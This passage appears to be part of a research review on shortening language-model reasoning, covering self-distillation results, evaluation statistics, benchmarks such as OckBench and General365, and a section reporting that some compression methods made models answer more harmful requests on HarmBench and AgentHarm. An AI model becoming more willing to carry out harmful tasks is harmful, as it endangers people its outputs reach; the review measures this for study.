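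To test this, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning switched off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems from DAPO-Math-17k, using either GRPO or SDPO. With 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and shortened answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512 problems, further shortening began to lower SDPO's training score relative to GRPO's. GRPO's answers grew longer as problems were added.

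On AIME 2024 and MATH500, which contained none of the training problems, GRPO's final scores rose with the number of training problems. SDPO's scores fell most when it trained on the fewest problems, and even with the whole collection they stayed below the untrained model's. SDPO therefore generalized worst from the small training sets that had made it look most efficient on the training problems.

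The experiment changes the number of problems, which is not quite the same as changing their variety. A model trained on a single problem also sees it repeatedly and may memorize the answer. SDPO succeeded in chemistry with about 2,160 training questions, though 512 problems were already too many for it in mathematics. This suggests that variety matters more than number. A cleaner test would keep the number of problems the same and vary only the number of problem types.

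Kim and colleagues show that an efficiency gain found on a narrow set of tasks may not extend to a wider one. They do not show that gains found on mathematics fail in other fields, because all the harder tests in their study are mathematics and they did not test a model trained on chemistry in any other field. The 40,000 problems in DeepScaleR are a fairly broad training set by comparison, which may be one reason why models compressed on them kept their accuracy on science and code. The methods used to compress those models also reward correct answers that a model found without seeing the solution, so they put less pressure on it to sound certain.

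The companion paper suggests that the harm might also differ between tasks because of the tools a model can use. When a model can run code or search for facts, the results may reveal its errors, so it depends less on doubting itself. Kim and colleagues have not tested this, and nearly all their evidence about doubt comes from mathematics.

### Later tests of self-distillation

Other researchers have confirmed that self-distillation can damage mathematical reasoning, usually by less than 40%. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models and tested them on three competitions. All five scored lower after training, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. The largest loss, from 37.2% to 30.8%, is 17% in relative terms.

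They also isolated the effect of including the solution in the teacher's prompt. With a larger model as the teacher and no solution in its prompt, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2% to 39.2%. With the solution in the same teacher's prompt, the student fell to 35.0%. Both runs limited training answers to 4,096 tokens, so that limit can't have caused the reversal. Giving a self-teacher only the final answer hurt performance less than giving it the full solution, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that worked-out reasoning suppresses doubt the most.

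The loss appeared mainly when the models could reason at length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better. At 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they matched the originals or fell behind. A developer working within a short limit could reasonably prefer the self-distilled model. Li and colleagues' compressed model similarly gained on code because fewer of its answers were cut off.

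Some of the earlier reported gains in mathematics may have had little to do with showing the teacher the solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the largest lasting gains when the teacher used its long-reasoning mode and the student trained and took the tests with that mode switched off. In that setup, students whose teachers saw only the problem outscored students whose teachers also saw the solution, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion. When teacher, student and test all used the same mode, self-distillation produced no lasting gain.

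The teachers did use the solution. When given the solution, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 58.6% of the problems it had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, compared with none without it. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, teachers with the solution flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. A teacher can evidently reach the right answer from a solution without detecting the student's mistake, so suppressed doubt is probably not the only weakness in what it teaches.

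Giving the teacher less information may avoid some of the damage. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the full solution with a more abstract hint in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*. Hints that named the problem's category, or described the problem without specifying a method, produced gains on average at both model sizes tested, although the best kind of hint varied with the model and the task.

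The damage also extends beyond mathematics. *Denser ≠ Better*, cited in Robert and Qader's (2026) review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, found that token-by-token teaching on the full chain of thought helped with tool use, where the reasoning is short, but hurt in both mathematics and science. The length and variety of the reasoning a task requires may therefore predict the outcome better than its subject does. Robert and Qader also warn that one AIME question is worth more than three points and that repeated runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15. The 20-point drops in Kim and colleagues' experiments are too large for this variation alone to explain, but it could explain many of the smaller differences between versions of self-distillation.

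## How the choice of tasks and scores changes the verdict

A shortened model can look better than the original on mathematics and worse on other tasks. A study's verdict on the method then depends on which tests it includes, how many questions they contain and how it combines the results.

### Averages and worst results

Suppose a method raises accuracy by 1 point on each of four mathematics tests and lowers it by 10 points on a logic test. A study that runs only the mathematics tests finds a small improvement. Adding the logic test reveals the 10-point loss, but a study that reports only the average across all five tests shows a drop of 1.2 points.

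| Summary | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics tests only | +1 |
| Average of the five tests | −1.2 |
| Average of the two fields | −4.5 |
| Each field separately | Mathematics +1, logic −10 |
| Worst field | −10 |

Many developers would accept an average loss of 1.2 points in return for a large token saving, but someone who needs to solve logic puzzles would lose 10 points. The five-test average also depends on how many mathematics tests the researchers run. With ten mathematics tests, each up by 1 point, the gains would offset the 10-point loss on logic puzzles and the average change would be zero. Averaging within each field first removes that problem, but it still gives every field the same weight, whatever the user needs.

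An average across several tests can hide a large loss on one of them. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), two versions of a method shortened a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's output by 73% and 79% across MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, law-school admission questions and GPQA. Average accuracy went from 59.6% to 57.7% with one version and to 60.6% with the other. The 1.9-point fall could mean a loss of 1.9 points on each test, or about 7.5 points on one and none on the rest. Only the first would be good evidence that the efficiency gain generalizes.

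Reporting the result from the worst field is useful, but that result is partly due to chance. If a method has no real effect in any of five fields, and chance typically moves each measured change by 2 points, the worst of the five will show a loss of about 2.3 points on average. A bad result in one field therefore needs a second test on new questions before it can be attributed to the method.

### Sampling error

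The standard error of an accuracy score measures how much the score would typically vary with a different set of similar questions:

standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*]

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. With 30 AIME questions and 50% accuracy, it is about 9 points. With 550 puzzles and 15% accuracy, roughly R1-7B's score on the puzzles in OptimalThinkingBench, it is about 1.5 points. A range of two standard errors either side of the score runs from 32% to 68% for AIME, but only from 12% to 18% for the puzzles. VeriThinker's 6.6-point loss on those puzzles is therefore unlikely to be chance, while its 2-point loss on 60 competition problems could easily be.

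However, the 550 puzzles come from only 11 programs, so the small standard error applies to further puzzles of the same 11 types. For a claim about logic in general, the effective sample size is closer to 11 than to 550.

Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions is more precise, because only the answers that change matter. If *g* answers go from wrong to right and *l* go from right to wrong, then

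change in accuracy = (*g* − *l*) / *n*, with a standard error of about √(*g* + *l*) / *n*

Suppose compression corrects 12 wrong answers on a 200-question test and makes 8 right answers wrong. Accuracy rises by 2 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. At 50% accuracy, treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give a standard error of 5 points. Readers can calculate the more accurate standard error only if the researchers publish how many answers changed in each direction.

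Even this precision is often too low to support a claim of no loss. If a tenth of the 198 answers on GPQA-Diamond change, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the test could easily miss a real loss of 3 or 4 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,000 questions.

### What repeated sampling fixes

Researchers often run each AIME problem many times and average the results. This reduces the luck in how the model happens to answer, but not the luck in which problems the competition happens to contain. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two:

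variance of the score = (variance between problems + variance within problems / *R*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of problems and *R* is the number of runs on each. The variance between problems reflects how much the model's chance of success differs across problems, while the variance within problems reflects how much its results differ across runs on the same problem. The standard error is the square root of the total.

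Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 30 AIME problems, never solves another 10 and solves the remaining 10 half the time. The variance between problems is then 0.167 and the variance within them is 0.083.

| Runs per problem | Standard error for new problems (points) | Standard error for the same 30 problems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 7.5 | 0 |

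After 16 runs, the researchers know quite precisely how well the model does on this year's problems, but little more than before about how it would do on next year's.

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of variance with 16 models and 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repetition would have reduced the uncertainty about the median model's score on new problems by only 14%. Counting all 495 runs as independent questions made that uncertainty look about half as large as it was. With the correct calculation, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

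They used a setting that makes a model's answers fairly consistent, so repeating runs would help more in tests that allow more randomness. It should also help more when comparing a model before and after compression. Both versions face the same problems, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out and more of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs.

Repeating a test doesn't correct an error that occurs in every run. If a marking program can't parse a model's answers, as probably happened with ACPBench, more runs will give the same misleading score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the choice of prompt, judge and temperature (the setting for randomness) also affects scores, and that adding questions or more runs at the same settings won't show by how much. Testing a single compressed model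 also doesn't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

### OckBench

In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) measure accuracy and token use in mathematics, code and science, and they have since added models from 2026. To choose the questions, they ran a varied group of models on a large pool from existing tests, including AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond. They kept problems with an average accuracy between 10% and 90%, then selected those on which the models' output lengths varied most. The final set has 100 mathematics, 60 programming and 40 science questions.

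Du and colleagues count the tokens in both the reasoning and the answer. Models split text into tokens differently, but when the researchers recounted one model's output with several other models' tokenizers, the totals differed by at most 10%.

That is tiny compared with the differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum effort setting averaged 83,585 tokens per answer, while GPT-5.4 at medium effort averaged 3,177, and both solved about 82% of the problems. Du and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which output lengths vary widely, which exaggerates such gaps, so everyday questions would not necessarily show the same 26-fold difference.

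Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus show how much the breakdown by field matters.

| Field | Opus 4.6, accuracy (tokens) | Opus 4.7, accuracy (tokens) | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.0% (41,964) | 81.0% (11,406) | −73% |
| Code | 88.3% (7,187) | 85.0% (1,878) | −74% |
| Science | 70.0% (27,217) | 85.0% (6,076) | −78% |
| All 200 problems | 84.5% (28,582) | 83.0% (7,481) | −74% |

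The newer version wrote about a quarter as much in every field, but its accuracy fell by 7 points in mathematics and rose by 15 in science. Over all 200 problems, the shorter output seems to lower accuracy by 1.5 points. When each field has equal weight, accuracy rises from 82.1% to 83.7%, and the shorter output seems to do no harm. The sample is too small to settle the matter, since the gain in science is six questions and the loss in mathematics is seven.

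Du and colleagues combine accuracy and tokens in a score called OckScore:

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + *T* / 10,000)

where accuracy is a percentage, *T* is the average number of tokens and ln is the natural logarithm. Opus 4.7 loses 5.6 points for its length and scores 77.4, while Opus 4.6 loses 13.5 and scores 71.0. The project page for OckBench has ranked models differently, by tokens divided by accuracy, with lower figures better. With no reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 averages 260 tokens and solves 26% of the problems, or 10 tokens per point of accuracy. At medium effort, it averages 4,692 tokens and solves 86%, or about 55 tokens per point. The ratio therefore favours a setting that fails on three-quarters of the problems, while OckScore gives it 25.7 and the medium setting 82.2.

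Du and colleagues also used the benchmark to test two ways of shortening reasoning, but they label those results as mathematics only. One method, DIET, penalizes long outputs less on harder problems during training. It cut R1-7B's average output from 41,415 tokens to 23,671 and raised accuracy from 14.5% to 15.5%. These results don't show whether the saving carries over to code or science.

### Token use by field in frontier models

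Users of leading models can shorten reasoning without training by choosing a lower effort setting. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compares effort settings on seven benchmarks. The table shows the effect of moving from a higher setting to a lower one. The token savings are approximate because they are calculated from the accuracy changes and efficiency ratios in the paper.

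| Model and change of setting | Test | Token saving | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, extra high to medium | MMLU-Pro | 83% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high to medium | LiveCodeBench | 69% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high to medium | AIME 2025 | 56% | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, maximum to high | GPQA-Diamond | 64% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, maximum to high | Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 36% | −2.4 |

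For GPT-5.2, the saving was largest on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, and smallest on competition mathematics. Measuring only on AIME would have underestimated the saving on the other tasks. The changes in accuracy are small, and several could be due to chance.

Wani and colleagues also compared reasoning models with versions that do not reason at length. The gain in accuracy per additional token was highest on AIME, good on code and instruction following, and low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. A method that removes the same share of reasoning tokens from every task will therefore probably do more harm on the tasks where those tokens add the most accuracy.

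Public figures for newer models are less detailed. On 4 September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index and 4 points ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, it reported Astra level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol, which matches the scores in version 4.3 of the index (53 for Astra and Fable 5.1, 47 for Sol). The company had been revising the index in stages, so the difference probably comes from a change in the tests or their scoring rather than in the models.

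Astra's cost advantage over Fable 5.1 also depended on the task. Astra cost about 40% as much per task on the general index and about 60% as much on the coding index, even though it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the coding tests.

### Reasoning without specialist knowledge

OckBench leaves out problems that are hard to reason through but need little expertise. Liu, An and colleagues (2026) wrote 365 such problems for *General365* and added 1,095 variants, all of which need only school knowledge. In one, five people stand in order of age, and the solver must combine 15 clues about their ages, clothes, shoes and home countries to find every possible age for one of them.

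Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored highest of the 26 models tested, at 62.8%, followed by Gemini-3-Flash at 60.8% and GLM-5 at 59.9%. The public leaderboard kept by Liu and colleagues lists the same 26 models, which do not include GPT-6.2 Astra or other leading models of late 2026. Those newer models would probably do better.

The table compares DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking and chat versions, all in per cent except the last column.

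| Type of difficulty | Gemini-3-Pro | DeepSeek, thinking | DeepSeek, chat | Advantage of thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many constraints at once | 65.3 | 57.1 | 40.7 | 16.4 |
| Listing and checking cases | 64.3 | 62.5 | 46.9 | 15.6 |
| Space and time | 57.6 | 45.1 | 26.1 | 19.0 |
| Trial and backtracking | 66.8 | 64.9 | 50.3 | 14.6 |
| Misleading wording or rules | 55.7 | 49.2 | 37.1 | 12.1 |
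| Unstated information | 68.8 | 52.3 | 29.6 | 22.7 |
| Finding the best strategy | 50.8 | 48.3 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| Probability and uncertainty | 54.5 | 53.4 | 35.2 | 18.2 |
| All problems | 62.8 | 54.9 | 37.6 | 17.3 |

Long reasoning seems to help with every type of problem, but it helps about twice as much when the task is to find the best strategy as when the wording is misleading. Compression could therefore harm performance by quite different amounts on problems that would be grouped under "logic" in a summary. Liu and colleagues did not test any compressed models, so this remains a prediction.

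Liu and colleagues conclude from the low scores that models' reasoning depends heavily on the field. The scores are weak evidence for that, because the researchers removed problems that leading models solved easily. Many of the problems are also partly mathematical. About two-thirds of the original 365 have numerical answers, and one requires counting the seating arrangements that satisfy a list of conditions.

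Gemini-3-Pro averaged roughly 14,000 tokens per answer, while some models with similar accuracy used 25,000 to 30,000. High accuracy on these problems evidently doesn't require the longest reasoning, so some models' reasoning may be compressible.

### Safety losses that accuracy tests miss

Compression can also change behaviour that reasoning tests don't measure. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares compressed models with their unmodified versions on four tests. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, and a model's score is the share it answers safely. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful tasks with software tools, so a lower score is better. FaithEval has questions whose answers the accompanying text doesn't contain, and the model should say that it can't answer them from the text. MMLU-ProX has exam questions in 29 languages.

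The methods included L1, VeriThinker, TokenSkip, O1-Pruner, model merging and the instruction "Be concise." Zeng and colleagues added their own method, which trains a model on pairs of responses in which the better response is also the shorter one. Qwen3-8B was tested with the widest range of methods, including both versions of L1.

| Qwen3-8B (%) | HarmBench | AgentHarm (lower is better) | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX |
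|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| L1, exact length | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| L1, maximum length | 58.0 | 61.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 |
| "Be concise." | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 60.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 |

Both versions of L1 lost 10 points or more on HarmBench while improving on FaithEval and MMLU-ProX. With 400 requests, a loss of that size is about three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. A language model judged whether responses were safe, but people agreed with it on 90% of a sample of 513.

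Zeng and colleagues suggest that compression may overwrite safety training, or remove reasoning in which the model considers possible harm. Shorter output alone can't explain the loss, because L1 with a maximum length lost 10.8 points on HarmBench and TokenSkip lost only 3.5, though both averaged about 500 tokens.

The kind of damage also varied between models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 barely changed the HarmBench score but lowered the FaithEval score by 14 to 16 points. VeriThinker's version of R1-7B lost 10 points on MMLU-ProX but only 1 on HarmBench. Testing only one model on one of these measures would have missed most of the damage.

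To combine each result with the change in length, Zeng and colleagues use the score

E = (*A* / *A*₀)² × √(*T*₀ / *T*)

where *A* and *T* are the compressed model's score and average tokens, and *A*₀ and *T*₀ are those of the unmodified model. A value above 1 is supposed to mean a net benefit. The exact-length version of L1 scores 0.81 on HarmBench, 1.29 on FaithEval and 1.39 on MMLU-ProX. The average is 1.16, which looks like a clear improvement. Zeng and colleagues therefore report each score separately.

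Separate scores can still hide a safety loss because, like E³, they let token savings make up for lower accuracy. O1-Pruner lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's HarmBench score, the share of its responses that were safe, from 64.2% to 54.2%, but it also halved the length of the responses, so E was 1.02. One merged model's HarmBench score fell from 71.5% to 62.0%, and its E was still 1.33. Zeng and colleagues describe O1-Pruner's results as possibly favourable, but few developers would accept a 10-point rise in unsafe responses in exchange for shorter responses to harmful requests.

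Their own method shows that compression doesn't have to make a model less safe. It raised the HarmBench scores of two models, and the 3.8-point drop on a third, Qwen3-8B, could be due to chance. But the saving on Qwen3-8B did not carry over even to harder mathematics. Its reasoning became 19% shorter on GSM8K and MATH500 but 4–7% longer on AIME.

### What a claim of general efficiency should report

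OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A developer would need to publish more than an average to support such a claim across different kinds of task.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, discuss adaptive reasoning, meaning whether a model changes its reasoning appropriately when the task or the evidence changes. They ask researchers to state the resources a model used, such as tokens, samples and tools, and to report separate results before any combined score. These rules also suit compression, although the paper is not about it. The rules and the problems described above suggest the following minimum.

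| What to report | What readers can then check |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and total tokens in each field, for one trained model at one setting | Whether the same model saves tokens and stays accurate |
| The worst field, with its standard error | Whether an average hides a serious loss |
| The number of questions and runs, and how many answers changed in each direction | How large a loss the test could have missed |
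| The length limit, and the share of answers cut off or unreadable | Whether a gain comes from better reasoning or only from finished, readable answers |
| Results for a model trained on the same problems without the shortening | Whether the shortening itself caused the change |
| Safety results, with no credit for shorter responses | Whether the model became more willing to help with harmful requests |

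Kim and Kim also propose a stronger kind of test, which changes one feature of a problem and compares the model's behaviour before and after. For a compressed model, researchers could change the names in a logic puzzle and reorder its clues. The model's accuracy and the length of its reasoning should stay about the same. They could then change the clues so that the solver has to consider more cases, and the model should reason for longer. A model that judges difficulty by surface features, such as the presence of numbers, would probably fail one of these tests.

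A second test would add a clue partway through a puzzle that contradicts something the model has already concluded. A model that still checks its work should revise that conclusion, but keep it if the added clue is irrelevant. This would directly measure whether the compressed model still reconsiders its conclusions when it should, which counting words such as "wait" cannot do. The unmodified model would have to take the same tests with the same token limit, because a change meant to be superficial can make a puzzle harder.
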